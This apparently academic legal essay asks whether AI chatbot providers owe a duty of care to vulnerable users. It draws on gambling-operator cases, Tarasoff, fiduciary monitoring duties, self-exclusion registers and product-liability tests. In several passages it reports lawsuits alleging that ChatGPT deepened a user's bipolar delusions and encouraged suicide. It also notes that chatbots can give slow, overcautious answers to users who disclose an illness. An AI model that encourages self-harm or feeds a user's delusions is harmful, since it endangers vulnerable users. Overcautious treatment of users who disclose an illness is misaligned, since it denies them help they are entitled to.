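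Mrs Ashton's lawyers tried to show that Betfair had done more than stand by. According to Sigmalive's *Οικογένεια στη Βρετανία κατηγόρησε στοιχηματική εταιρεία ότι ενθάρρυνε τον τζόγο* (2026), they relied on free bets and other inducements, and on the design of a product they called addictive. This was a sensible argument, because English judges are much more willing to hold people liable for making a danger worse than for failing to rescue someone from it.

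Mr Justice Swift dismissed the family's claim in *Ashton v TSE Malta LP* on 13 November 2026. Andrews (2026) summarises his reasoning in *High Court gives important judgment on gambling operators’ duty of care*, written for the barristers' chambers of two of Betfair's lawyers. The judge held that an operator can owe a duty only in respect of psychiatric injury that it could foresee. He thought it probably could foresee such injury if it had notice that a customer had a diagnosed gambling disorder, or notice of conduct extreme enough to show that the customer had no control left. He found that the evidence did not establish that Ashton had a gambling disorder, so Betfair could not have foreseen the injury. He did not need to decide whether Betfair's conduct had caused the death.

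The family had asked for a wider duty and argued that the Gambling Commission's rules for operators should either create it or set the standard of care. Andrews sets out the judge's reasons for refusing. Operators find it hard to identify customers at risk, and the common law gives weight to personal autonomy. The regulator deals with a much wider range of harm than negligence does, and its rules are too imprecise to decide who should pay damages. Section 24(8) of the Gambling Act 2005 also provides that breaking the Commission's code does not by itself make an operator liable in a civil claim.

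In *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators* (Evans, 2026), Bethan Lloyd, a lawyer at the firm Wiggin, says the ruling matters mainly because it narrows when an operator can be held to have known of a disorder. That seems right. Many people with a disorder have never been diagnosed, let alone told a bookmaker about a diagnosis. Extreme behaviour may not be enough either, since Gibson lost an average of about £12,300 a month for ten years, more than twice what Ashton lost in his last full month, and that did not make Gibson's disorder obvious enough. Someone who has never seen a doctor and still appears to be coping would meet neither condition.

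The inquest and the civil trial reached different conclusions even about whether Ashton was ill. At the inquest in 2023, the coroner concluded that a gambling disorder contributed to his death. The two conclusions can both stand, because inquests and civil trials have different purposes and hear different evidence, but Betfair would have had to judge whether he was ill while he was alive. The two conditions may change. Andrews, writing three days after the ruling, mentions no appeal, but the Court of Appeal deliberately left the question of duty open in *Gibson* and could still answer it differently.

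### Tarasoff and the duty to protect other people

The best-known American case on the duties that come with knowing about a danger arose from psychotherapy. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley that he meant to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. Officers let him go because he seemed rational, and the psychologist's superior ordered no further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later Poddar killed her.

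In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim once they determine, or by the standards of their profession should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. The duty rests on the special relationship between therapist and patient, because people do not normally have to control what others do. Psychiatrists had objected that nobody can predict violence reliably. The judges replied that the law required only the ordinary skill of the profession, and that the therapists in this case had predicted the violence.

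In 1985 California's legislature narrowed the duty, making therapists liable for failing to protect others only if the patient had communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. The change resembles the shift from *Gibson*, where the parties argued over what Betfair ought to have known, to *Ashton*, where the judge looked for a diagnosis or something equally clear. In both countries, lawmakers or judges worried that the standard seemed open-ended, and tied it more closely to what the defendant had actually been told.

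*Tarasoff* protects people other than the patient, so it offers limited help to a susceptible user. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), the parents of a young woman who had died by suicide argued that her psychiatrist should have warned them. The California Court of Appeal refused to extend the duty to warn to patients who endanger only themselves, because the loss of confidentiality would damage treatment too much. But it accepted that a psychiatrist who knows a patient is suicidal may have to take reasonable steps to prevent the death, as part of treating the patient properly.

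Whether a duty exists depends on the relationship between the parties as much as on what the defendant knew. The pastors at Grace Community Church in California counselled Kenneth Nally, aged 24, and knew that he had attempted suicide. He later killed himself. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that the pastors had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. The court confined such duties to hospitals and professionals who treat patients, partly because it feared that liability would discourage people from offering counsel. A chatbot provider would naturally compare itself to the pastors, but the comparison is weak in one respect. A church offers comfort as part of its ministry, while a provider runs a business that millions of people use for emotional support and that it can redesign for all of them at once.

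### What OpenAI knew before two shootings

Lior proposes extending a duty to protect or warn to AI companies. The case of the user in British Columbia shows what this would change. OpenAI suspended her account in June 2025 and decided against telling the authorities. In February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI later said her conversations had not met its threshold for contacting the police, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It also disclosed that she had opened a second account after it closed the first.

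OpenAI could hardly deny noticing her, because its staff had discussed her account and acted on it. The remaining dispute is over what they should have concluded. Under the original *Tarasoff* rule, the question would be whether a reasonable company in OpenAI's position should have recognised a serious danger. California's 1985 statute would require much more, a serious threat against people whom OpenAI could reasonably have identified. An AI company held to the same rules as a Californian therapist might therefore have had no duty, depending on what she wrote. Lior's proposal would do the most good if the duty included telling the police about a danger to people nobody could yet name, but that version would also be the most likely to produce false alarms.

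The second account is a reminder of *Calvert*, because a suspended user can find another service within minutes. Suspension also ends the conversations from which the company learned that something was wrong.

OpenAI has made a different argument about the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, in which two people died. In September 2026 it argued that it could not have known of the danger. The same defence succeeded for Betfair against Gibson, but Betfair had to rely on records of bets and on what a customer chose to tell it, while a chatbot provider holds the user's own words. A court judging OpenAI's argument has to decide when a company "knows" something that a user has typed to its software.

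A company might be taken to know only what an employee has read, or to know everything in its logs, which is more than any organisation could act on. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide what a cryptocurrency trader knew when its program bought and sold at about 250 times the market price. No person had made the trades. The program did only what its programmer had written it to do, so the judges looked to his state of mind. That approach would make it hard to show that a chatbot provider knew anything about an individual user. It also suits language models badly, because no programmer decides in advance how a model will respond to a user's confession.

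The most sensible line lies between those two answers. If a company builds software to detect signs of suicidal planning, and that software flags a conversation, the company should count as having notice of it even if nobody has opened the file, because the company chose to look for those signs. The Raine family says that OpenAI's systems were counting Adam's references to suicide while he was still alive. If their account is right, their case would be strong on this test.

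### When users say what is wrong

Betfair had to guess at Gibson's state of mind from stakes and house sales, but chatbot users often describe theirs directly. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot in March that she has bipolar disorder and has stopped taking her medication. In April she mentions that she has not slept for three days, and asks for help with a letter instructing an estate agent to sell her house at once to fund an invention. The letter is an ordinary request on its own, but with what she said in March, it looks like part of a manic episode, in which people often make ruinous decisions. A bookmaker would almost never receive information this clear, and it comes close to the notice of a diagnosis that Mr Justice Swift described.

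If the chatbot stores details from past conversations, such as the name of her dog, to make itself more useful, the provider cannot easily claim that it no longer knew about her illness because the March conversation was long over.

The company might also say that it cannot check whether she is telling the truth. People write fiction, ask on behalf of friends, and diagnose themselves after reading an article. Crown wanted a psychologist's letter before it let Harry Kakavas back into its casino, and no one would want to produce one before asking a chatbot for help. But a provider needs less certainty than a bookmaker, whose main remedy is to stop taking the customer's bets, which is a serious thing to do by mistake. The chatbot can ask how she has been sleeping, suggest that she show the letter to someone she trusts before sending it, and still help her write it. If she is writing fiction,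 this takes her only a few extra seconds. Under Hand's formula, the burden of the precaution is small, so a fairly weak signal is enough to justify it.

The rule works less well for people who do not know they are ill. The bereaved man in the opening example would not have told the chatbot he was psychotic, because he believed his brother was really speaking to him. The company would know no more about his illness than if he had concealed it, as Gibson did. A duty triggered by knowledge will therefore protect a frightened user who says she is thinking of suicide far better than a user whose illness keeps him from doubting his delusions.

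Users who do disclose may also get worse service as a result. Someone who mentions a past depression once and then gets slow, overcautious answers to every question will learn not to mention it again. Britain adds a legal risk, because the Equality Act 2010 forbids businesses to treat disabled customers unfavourably for reasons connected with their disability unless the treatment is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. A provider would struggle to justify closing the account of everyone who disclosed bipolar disorder, but could much more easily defend taking extra care in conversations where the illness matters.

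### Why a company might prefer not to know

If a company's duty begins only when it actually knows that a user is in danger, it has a reason to avoid finding out. Suppose that 1,000 of a company's users are in danger and it has no system for identifying them. It then has no duty to any of them. Now suppose it installs a system that identifies 600 of them, and by replying carefully it saves 400. The families of the other 200 can show that the company knew. They may not all win, since the company has to take only reasonable care, but it must defend itself against 200 claims that it would not have faced without the system. Its lawyers might well advise against installing the system, even though it would prevent 400 injuries.

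Constructive knowledge reverses the incentive. If a court decides that a reasonable provider would have installed the system, a provider without it is treated as knowing about the 600 it would have found. That provider faces up to 600 claims without the system and up to 200 with it. The argument depends on whether courts will say what a reasonable provider would have found, and judges in the gambling cases have been reluctant to do so.

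Some evidence suggests that people respond to these incentives. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that adopted mandatory duties to warn after *Tarasoff* with states that did not, and estimated in 2014 that the mandatory laws increased homicides by about 5 per cent. He suggested that therapists may avoid exploring a patient's violent thoughts, or that patients may stop disclosing them. The figure is far from settled, because comparisons between states can reflect other differences in crime, but it is a reason not to assume that a duty to act on dangerous knowledge must make people safer.

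A provider may also argue that its competitors do not look either. Hand rejected that kind of argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the American coast. Radio weather reports would have warned the crews to stay in harbour, but the tugs had no working receivers, and few tug owners supplied them at the time. Hand still held the owners responsible, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a cheap and obvious precaution. OpenAI would have a weaker defence based on common practice than the tug owners had, since it already scans conversations for signs of a crisis.

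### The duty to find out

Fiduciary law offers a more direct reply. It applies to people who have undertaken to act for another in a relationship of trust, as trustees do for beneficiaries and directors do for a company. They cannot excuse themselves by saying they did not know what was happening if their job included keeping themselves informed.

In *Bartlett v Barclays Bank Trust Co* (1980), a bank was trustee of nearly all the shares in a family property company. The company's directors lost heavily on a speculative development near the Old Bailey in London. The bank had relied on the information it received as an ordinary shareholder and did not know how risky the project was. The judge held the bank liable because a trustee with that much control should have made sure it received enough information to protect the beneficiaries, and with that information it could have stopped the project.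 English lawyers would call this a duty of care and reserve the word "fiduciary" for duties of loyalty, but under either label the duty to find out arises from the trustee's position.

American company law has a similar rule. After an outbreak of listeria in Blue Bell ice cream killed three people, a shareholder sued the company's directors. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed the claim to go ahead because the alleged facts suggested that the board had made no real effort to set up a system for monitoring food safety. The directors' ignorance of the contamination did not help them, since they were accused of failing to set up the system that would have kept them informed. By the same reasoning, a chatbot provider with no monitoring for users in crisis would be in breach for that failure and could not use the lack of monitoring as a defence.

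A user who relies on these cases must first show that the provider is in a comparable position of trust. The law professor Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that companies that collect personal data should count as "information fiduciaries", because users have to reveal a great deal to them and cannot see what they do with it. His argument seems stronger for chatbots than for the search engines and social networks he had in mind, since people tell a chatbot about their marriages and fears and ask it what to do. They also expect the chatbot to be on their side, whereas Kakavas could not claim to have expected that of Crown.

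Lina Khan and David Pozen replied to Balkin in 2019 that the directors of these companies already owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders, who profit when users stay online longer. A second loyalty to users would conflict with the first whenever a susceptible user was also a heavy one. This is a good reason to doubt that providers could behave like trustees in every respect. It is a weaker objection to a limited duty to find out, because a company can look for signs of danger without giving up its profits, as Blue Bell could have done by testing its ice cream. The Delaware standard is also low. Directors generally lose only if they made no good-faith effort to monitor the risk, so a provider could meet the standard with a poor monitoring system but not without one.

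The harder problem is how much a provider must find out. A chatbot shouldn't have to take a psychiatric history before it answers a routine request. Ordinary negligence offers a workable limit, since it requires only the inquiries a reasonable provider would make given what it already knows. When the bereaved man wrote that he sensed his dead brother in the room, the chatbot might have needed to ask only whether his brother ever told him to do anything. Most of the thousand would have said no and thought little of it, and the provider would have learned what it needed to know from his answer.

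## The view that users should be able to bind themselves

A user who knows that she is sometimes at risk can tell the company in advance, so the company does not have to find out for itself. Gamblers have long done this through self-exclusion. For example, a gambler who fears losing control can ask a bookmaker to refuse her bets for a year, and the bookmaker must keep refusing however hard she later argues. Ethicists and psychiatrists call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without following it.

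Adults choose self-exclusion for themselves, so people who believe adults should answer for their own choices have little reason to object to it. The company does not have to diagnose anyone, and its other customers can go on betting as before. Self-exclusion also fits the reasoning in *Kakavas*, because it lets a gambler decide before he reaches the table, while he still has control.

A critic may reply that the woman is as much an adult on Friday as she was on Monday, so it is not obvious why Monday's decision should bind her. Mill thought that people could not validly sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to abolish it. But a year without betting is far from slavery, and on Monday she expected Friday's urge and decided not to trust it. By Friday she has usually learned only that she wants to bet. The objection is stronger against long exclusions, because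 a man who bans himself for life at 22 will still be bound by that decision at 60.

### How Gamstop and BetStop work

Closing one account does little for a gambler who can open another elsewhere. "I'd exclude myself from one and another would pop up," one Australian told interviewers for the Australian Communications and Media Authority's *National Self-exclusion Register research* (2025). Britain's Gamstop, which opened in 2018, and Australia's BetStop, which opened in August 2023, therefore let gamblers exclude themselves from every licensed online operator in their country with one registration.

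To join BetStop, a person gives an email address and phone number, along with a name, date of birth and home address that the register checks against a document such as a driving licence. Operators then send their customers' details to the register to find out whether anyone matches. Some operators would prefer to receive the names of new registrants directly. Eccles (2025) rejected this in *Report of the Statutory Review of BetStop* because nearly 200 companies, some of them small and technically weak, would then hold a list of people who had trouble with gambling.

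The match can fail if a man registers as John and bets as Jon. Software that accepts near matches catches some of these cases, but a determined gambler can still get through. Eccles recounts a news report about a self-excluded man who lost more than A$70,000 after opening an account with a different first name, email address and phone number. Other self-excluded gamblers bet through a parent's or spouse's account. Operators also complain that some customers give false details on purpose, keep any winnings, and, if they lose, demand their stakes back on the grounds that they had excluded themselves.

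Gamstop lets people exclude themselves for between six months and five years, and nobody can cancel early. BetStop's terms run from three months to life, but people can apply to leave after three months. They must talk to a counsellor, psychologist or doctor, sign a declaration that they have done so, and wait seven days. People who had registered before could skip the three months, so leaving was easier for someone who kept relapsing than for a first-time user. The Australian Government's *Interactive Gambling Amendment (Gambling Reform) Bill 2026 Bill overview* (2026) proposed to end that exemption and to make applicants confirm their decision again after the seven days. Parliament passed the reforms in August 2026, and most of them take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Australian Government's *Gambling reforms 2026* (2026).

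Operators join the national scheme because the Gambling Commission's *3.5.5*, a condition of most British online gambling licences, requires it. An operator that breaks this condition may lose its licence, pay a financial penalty or face prosecution. The Gambling Commission's *3.5.3* requires an operator to close a self-excluded customer's account, return the money in it, and take the customer off its marketing lists within two days.

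The two schemes differ most when the chosen term runs out. Gamstop's *My exclusion has expired. How do I remove it?* explains that an exclusion continues for another seven years unless the user telephones to end it and then waits at least 24 hours. Gamstop does not tell people that their term is over. BetStop sends a reminder, and one former user told the Australian interviewers that it had prompted him to start betting again the same day. Operators may also resume advertising to people who have left BetStop. Eccles mentions one that emailed promotions to about 170 of them shortly after their exclusions ended. The Australian Government (2026) says that the new law will ban direct marketing of inducements to people for three months after they leave the register.

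### What a good scheme requires

Carran's *Online Self-Exclusion* (2025) sets out a code that any country could adopt. She drafted it with a group that included gambling companies, a regulator, treatment providers and people who had experienced gambling harm. Casino Guru, an online casino affiliate company, paid for the work, which is a reason for caution, although the code is stricter than Australian law in several respects.

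The code makes self-exclusion easy to start and hard to reverse. Under the code, gamblers should be able to exclude themselves at the first point of contact, without having to speak to anyone. If the operator has not yet checked their identity, it should freeze the account until it has. Gamblers should not be able to revoke a fixed-term exclusion they chose, whatever the reason, and an indefinite one should last at least five years. When the term ends, the exclusion should continue until the gambler asks to return and waits a further 24 hours. Operators should send no reminder, and should require returning customers to set a loss or deposit limit for at least six months.

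These rules need legal backing, because users have not really bound themselves if a company can release them whenever they ask. Carran cites *Ritz Hotel Casino v Al Geabury* (2015) to show that an English court may treat a gambler's decision to end an exclusion as valid even if the scheme did not formally allow it.

Carran would also let people exclude themselves from selected kinds of gambling, or from gambling at recurring times such as weekends and paydays. A "panic button" would block all gambling with an operator for 24 hours. She accepts that a partial exclusion may work less well than a full one, but some people who would never join a national register might agree to it. A chatbot scheme would probably depend on partial exclusions, because people use chatbots for many other purposes.

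### Whether self-exclusion works

Gamstop (2026) reported in July that 614,738 people were on its register, more than half of them for the full five years. The Gambling Survey for Great Britain estimated that 2.5 per cent of adults, about 1.3 million people, had a serious gambling problem in 2023, although its method may overstate the number. Even if everyone on Gamstop belonged to that group, the register would cover less than half of it. The Australian Communications and Media Authority's *BetStop* (2026) reported 40,160 active exclusions at the end of June. Research that Eccles cites found that only about a third of people who had bet in the past year had heard of the register.

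The fullest recent evidence on users' experience is the Australian regulator's survey of May and June 2025. Of the 381 respondents, 55 per cent scored as problem gamblers on a standard questionnaire. Among those who had bet on sport or racing online or by phone before joining, 81 per cent said they had stopped completely and 15 per cent said they had cut down. More than three-quarters of respondents said their quality of life had improved.

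These results probably overstate the scheme's success. The researchers invited 12,876 people who had agreed to take part in research, and only 3 per cent replied. If 80 per cent of the people invited had stopped or cut down, and 3.6 per cent of that group replied compared with 0.6 per cent of the rest, the overall response rate would be 3 per cent and the survey would report a success rate of 96 per cent, the same as the actual result. Keener users do seem to have been more likely to reply. Almost a quarter of respondents said they had named a support person, whom BetStop alerts if they try to leave, but Eccles puts the figure for active users at about one in ten.

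The survey also had no comparison group. People tend to register after a terrible loss, and some would have gambled less in the following months anyway. The studies of symptoms that Carran reviews often have the same weakness. One followed 235 self-excluded gamblers in Canada and found that their scores for problem gambling fell significantly and were still lower 12 months after the programme. Another, in British Columbia, found that most of the improvement came between one and six months after people joined. Neither study included similar gamblers who did not exclude themselves, so neither shows how much of the improvement the exclusion caused. Carran lists these limitations fairly, but overstates the evidence by saying it conclusively shows that self-exclusion is beneficial.

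Some people move their gambling elsewhere. In the Australian survey, a quarter of those who had already bet in person did so more often after joining BetStop, although almost nobody took up a new kind of gambling. Of those who had played online casino games, 13 per cent played more and 80 per cent played less or stopped. Australian law bans companies from offering these games, so the 13 per cent were probably using illegal sites. In a 2020 survey of Swedish online gamblers by Anders Håkansson and Carolina Widinghoff, more than a third of those who had excluded themselves nationally said they had gambled anyway. Few respondents had self-excluded, so the figure is rough.

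Licensed operators break the rules too. The Straight's *Bookie warned over BetStop breach as self-exclusion numbers grow* (2026) names six that the Australian regulator found in breach, including Tabcorp, which paid a fine of A$112,680. By August 2025, nearly 48,000 people had registered with BetStop and the regulator had received 669 complaints about it. Complaints may undercount breaches, because only about a third of the people surveyed knew that they could complain if an operator sent them advertising.

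The evidence is good enough to justify offering self-exclusion, since the people it restricts have asked for it and many say it helps. It does not justify dropping other protections, because many people with gambling problems never register.

### What someone could exclude from a chatbot

Exclusion from a whole chatbot service would be the easiest kind to define. The provider would close the account and refuse to reopen it for a year. That might suit a woman who uses a companion chatbot only for a romance she wants to end. It would suit her much less if she used a general-purpose chatbot for both the romance and her job. She might well not sign up for exclusion then, because she would lose a tool she works with every day, whereas a gambler loses nothing he needs when a bookmaker refuses his bet.

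A user could instead block only one kind of use. The provider would only need to know the time to block late-night sessions. Turning off long-term memory is also simple, and would make it harder for a chatbot to build on what she has confided over months. But it could remove the record of an illness that she wanted the chatbot to take into account.

Romantic role-play is harder to block, because the software has to recognise it. Most cases are obvious, but a novelist may need a love scene, and a husband may want to rehearse an apology. Blocking a whole topic is harder still, because a man who asks a chatbot not to discuss his dead brother may later need help with his brother's estate. The provider no longer has to diagnose the user, but it has to classify the conversation and will sometimes make mistakes. These are easier to accept when the user asked for the limit and could describe in his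 own words what it should cover.

Providers already have much of the necessary software. Character.AI announced in December 2024 that it would notify users after an hour-long session, and OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. The following month, OpenAI gave parents controls over teenagers' accounts, including quiet hours and a way to turn off memory. Those two settings would be a reasonable start to a self-exclusion scheme if adults could apply them to their own accounts and let someone else, such as a relative, control any changes.

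The nearest thing OpenAI has announced for adults is Trusted Contact, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (7 May 2026). A user names one adult, who must accept the role within a week. If OpenAI's software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the danger is serious, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason but none of the conversation.

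Trusted Contact could save lives, but it doesn't bind users, who can remove their contact at any time. A man who has begun to distrust his family, for example, may remove them. BetStop also lets people remove a support person, but it notifies that person. Trusted Contact responds only to self-harm, so it would not alert anyone to a manic spending spree. Experience with BetStop suggests that many users will never name a contact. Of the registrants surveyed who knew they could name a support person but had not, 45 per cent considered their gambling a private matter and 30 per cent were too embarrassed to ask.

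The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues came closer to true self-binding in a 2025 paper on chatbots and psychosis. Among other safeguards, they suggested "digital advance statements", in which people would say, while they are well, how a chatbot should respond if they show signs of relapse.

### Limits set before a manic episode

Bipolar disorder is a good test of the idea, because people who have been through several episodes often know how the next one will begin. A Californian with the disorder is already suing OpenAI. He alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

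Suppose a teacher has had two manic episodes. Both began with sleepless nights spent writing business plans, and during the second he borrowed £30,000. While he is well, he sets two limits on his chatbot for a year. It will not talk to him between midnight and six in the morning, and it will not help him borrow money or start a company. He also arranges for the provider to tell his sister if he asks to lift either limit.

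In April, on the tenth day of a new episode, he asks to lift both. He writes fluently that he was depressed and timid in January, and that an investor needs his plan by Friday. A healthy man might write the same message. The provider does not have to decide whether he is ill, because it can apply the rule he chose in January.

The rule has to say how long he must wait. If this episode lasts six weeks, it will end on day 42. The 24 hours in Carran's code would end on day 11, BetStop's seven days on day 17, and even a 30-day wait on day 40, when he was still manic. His wait has to outlast a manic episode, which can last for months without treatment, rather than a gambler's urge. The teacher himself is the best person to choose the period, in January, when he can remember how long his earlier episodes lasted. If he chose 60 days, he should also have to confirm his request when they end. Otherwise,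 a request he made while manic could take effect after he had recovered and forgotten it. He should be able to tighten the limits at once.

A long wait is unfair to him if he is well and the investor is real. The night-time limit would be a minor inconvenience, since he could write at seven in the morning. For the limit on business plans, the provider could allow an earlier exit if a doctor who knew him confirmed that he was well. BetStop requires only the applicant's own declaration that he has spoken to a professional, and a manic man might sign that without hesitation. Requiring a doctor's confirmation would bring diagnosis back into the scheme, but a doctor rather than the provider would make it.

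The night-time limit also carries a risk that a gambling ban does not. If the teacher becomes depressed and writes at two in the morning that he wants to die, a strict block would leave him without an answer when he most needed one. The provider should therefore respond to emergencies and let him reach crisis help at any hour, even if he sometimes exploits the exception.

Many people in his position seem to want something like this. Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) asked British people with bipolar disorder about documents in which a patient consents in advance to treatment that he may refuse when ill. Of the 565 who explained their views, 82 per cent were in favour, most of them because their thinking became distorted during episodes. The respondents volunteered for an online survey, so they may not be representative. Hospital treatment is also much more serious than limits on when someone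 can use a chatbot, but the reasoning is the same.

### Second accounts and other chatbots

The teacher's limits work only if he logs in to his usual account. During an episode he could open another account with a new email address, or use a chatbot that doesn't require one. To stop him, providers would have to know who all their users were. Bookmakers already do, because laws on money laundering and under-age gambling require them to check every customer's identity, so a national register adds little burden for other gamblers. Chatbot providers generally don't check names, and those that estimate a user's age still don't learn who the user is. A strict scheme would therefore affect all their users, because millions of people would have to identify themselves so that a few could bind themselves.

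It would be more sensible to start with limits that bind only the account. They are easy to evade, but Australian gamblers who still had other ways to bet told interviewers that losing the convenient one had helped. A new account would also have no record of the teacher's business plans or months of friendly conversation, which might make it less absorbing. But it would have no record of his illness, so the chatbot might treat his plans as ordinary.

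Moving to another company is just as easy. Britain can make bookmakers join Gamstop because they need a licence, but chatbot providers need no comparable licence. Legislators could require large providers to check a shared register, but it would hold more sensitive information than Gamstop's, because a provider would have to know that a person had asked for a limit on business plans or romance to enforce it. A register that recorded only a yes or no for each person would reveal less, but it would work only for exclusion from the whole service.

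No register can cover a downloadable model, because the teacher can run it on his own computer without any company receiving what he types. He could install software to block it, as Gamstop advises gamblers to do with betting sites, and let his sister keep the password. If he got round that too, a court might find, as the court did in *Calvert*, that he would have come to the same harm whatever the first company had done.

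Self-exclusion also does little for someone who has never been ill before. If the bereaved man in the opening example had no earlier episode to learn from, he would have had no reason to set a limit while he was well.

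## Designing for the users a product will foreseeably have

Self-exclusion would not have helped the bereaved man, but the provider could have designed its chatbot expecting that some users would be like him. Product liability law makes a company pay for injuries caused by defects in its products. In these cases, courts look mainly at the product and the people its maker should have expected to use it, so the man would not have to prove that the company knew anything about him.

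The maker chooses the design and receives complaints from all its customers, while a buyer may see one product for a few minutes before paying. Geistfeld, in *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation*, argues that the same market failure justifies liability for bad designs and for poor warnings. Buyers who cannot judge a danger will not pay extra to avoid it, so a maker that spends money on safety may lose customers to one that doesn't. The problem is worse when the harm depends on the user's vulnerability, because most buyers correctly expect to be safe and would not pay for the safeguard even if they understood it.

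The maker can also spread the cost of injuries across its customers. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand, and Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that manufacturers should pay for such injuries even if they had been careful. He reasoned that an injury can ruin the person who suffers it, whereas a manufacturer can insure against it and add the cost to its prices. A company with 10 million customers can cover $15 million a year in injury costs by charging each customer $1.50 more a year. Less vulnerable customers would then be paying for more vulnerable ones, and someone who believes that adults answer for their own choices may object to that, but $1.50 is a small loss compared with what an injured family would otherwise bear alone.

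### Blind pedestrians and chatbot users

*Haley v London Electricity Board* is the strongest authority for expecting some users to be fragile, although it was an ordinary negligence case about a pavement. Haley, who was blind, was walking to his bus when his white stick passed over the sloping handle of the workmen's hammer and he tripped. According to Casemine's summary of the case, the board argued that it owed blind people no special duty unless it had notice of them, and that such a duty would force workmen to prepare for every conceivable infirmity. The House of Lords rejected both arguments. Haley's stick would have touched a light fence about two feet high, and the Post Office already put such fences around its own trenches.

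*The Right to Live in the World* (tenBroek, 1966) gives the statistics behind the decision. There were 7,321 registered blind people in the London area and 107,000 in Great Britain, or about one person in 500. OpenAI estimates that about one in 667 weekly users shows explicit signs of suicidal planning, and about one in 1,430 shows signs of possible psychosis or mania.

Those shares are lower than one in 500, but they may be better evidence of foreseeability. OpenAI was counting people who were already using its product. Many registered blind people in 1964 never walked alone, so fewer than one pedestrian in 500 would have been blind. OpenAI's figures also cover only a single week, and more users will have a bad week at some point in a year. ChatGPT also reaches far more people, with over a billion users a week, than a trench that a few hundred people might pass in a day.

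However, the judges did not set a threshold of one in 500. Lord Reid thought there were public places where one would be surprised to meet a blind person alone, and the case was much easier because the fence was cheap. American courts had disagreed about similar accidents. In a 1955 case that tenBroek criticises, the North Carolina Supreme Court held that a city need not mark a drop at the edge of a path in daytime, when sighted people could see it. He points out that no city could plausibly claim that it did not expect blind pedestrians, so a court that refused them protection must be making a policy choice.

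Unlike many susceptible chatbot users, Haley knew about his condition. He was blind and used his stick competently, so the board only had to put up something the stick could find. A man who does not know he is psychotic has no such skill to rely on, so the provider would have to design a chatbot that behaves safely even if he takes no precautions.

### Two tests for a bad design

American courts apply stricter rules to goods than the negligence rule in *Haley*. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set out many of them in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which it approved in May 1997 (Henderson 1997, *Restatement Third, Torts*). Judges often adopt a Restatement's rules, although it is not a statute. The basic rule, quoted in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, is that a business that sells a defective product is liable for the harm the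 defect causes. The defect may be in the manufacture, like the one bad phone battery in a thousand, in the design, which every copy shares, or in the warnings. Claims against chatbot providers are mostly about design and warnings.

Courts have two main tests for a design defect. One is the consumer-expectation test, under which a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test works well for a chair that collapses under a person of normal weight, but less well when the people in danger are not ordinary consumers. Biscuits containing peanuts, for example, are what most customers expect, even though they can endanger someone with a peanut allergy.

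The test can still help a sensitive user. Linda Green, who worked in a Milwaukee hospital, developed a severe allergy to the latex gloves she wore there. A jury found the gloves defective and unreasonably dangerous. The Wisconsin Court of Appeals upheld the verdict in *Green v. Smith & Nephew AHP, Inc.* (2000), and the state's Supreme Court agreed in 2001. The Supreme Court reasoned that ordinary users did not expect the gloves to cause an allergy, and that Green could win even if the maker could not have foreseen the allergy. But the evidence suggested that between 5 and 17 per cent of users were sensitive to latex, a far larger share than any in OpenAI's estimates. In 2011, Wisconsin's legislature made such claims harder to win.

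Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the dangers of a design against its benefits and the cost of a safer one. The Restatement (Third) adopts a version of this test in which a claimant must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The law is more favorable to claimants in California, where most of the private claims against OpenAI are pending. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court allowed claimants to use either the risk-utility test or the consumer-expectations test. It also held that, once claimants prove that a product's design caused their injury, the maker must show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

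### A safeguard worth 75 cents

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, of whom 15,000 (0.15 per cent) are susceptible, the same share as in OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning. Each susceptible user has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of suffering a harm that a court would value at $10 million. A new safeguard would cut that chance to 1 in 20,000.

Without the safeguard, the provider can expect 1.5 cases a year, at a cost of $15 million. The safeguard halves the expected number of cases, a benefit worth $7.5 million a year, or 75 cents for each of 10 million users. It passes the risk-utility test only if it costs the average user less than that, including the time and usefulness lost when the chatbot interrupts people who are well. A single needless question about someone's mental state could easily cost 75 cents.

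Now suppose the provider can apply the safeguard to only the 15,000 susceptible users. The benefit is still $7.5 million, but it now justifies spending up to $500 on each of them. With that budget, the provider could pay a trained person to review the most worrying conversations.

Real detection would fall in between. If the software found 60 per cent of the susceptible users and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others, the provider would apply the safeguard to 9,000 people who needed it and 99,850 who did not. The safeguard would prevent 0.45 cases, a benefit of $4.5 million, which would justify a cost of up to about $41 for each flagged user.

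The answer also depends on the risk of harm. Nobody has measured that risk, so a jury would have to choose a figure for it after hearing about one death in detail. If the yearly chance of harm were 1 in 1,000 and the safeguard halved it, the limit for a safeguard that affected everyone would be $7.50 per user. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, the limit would be 7.5 cents.

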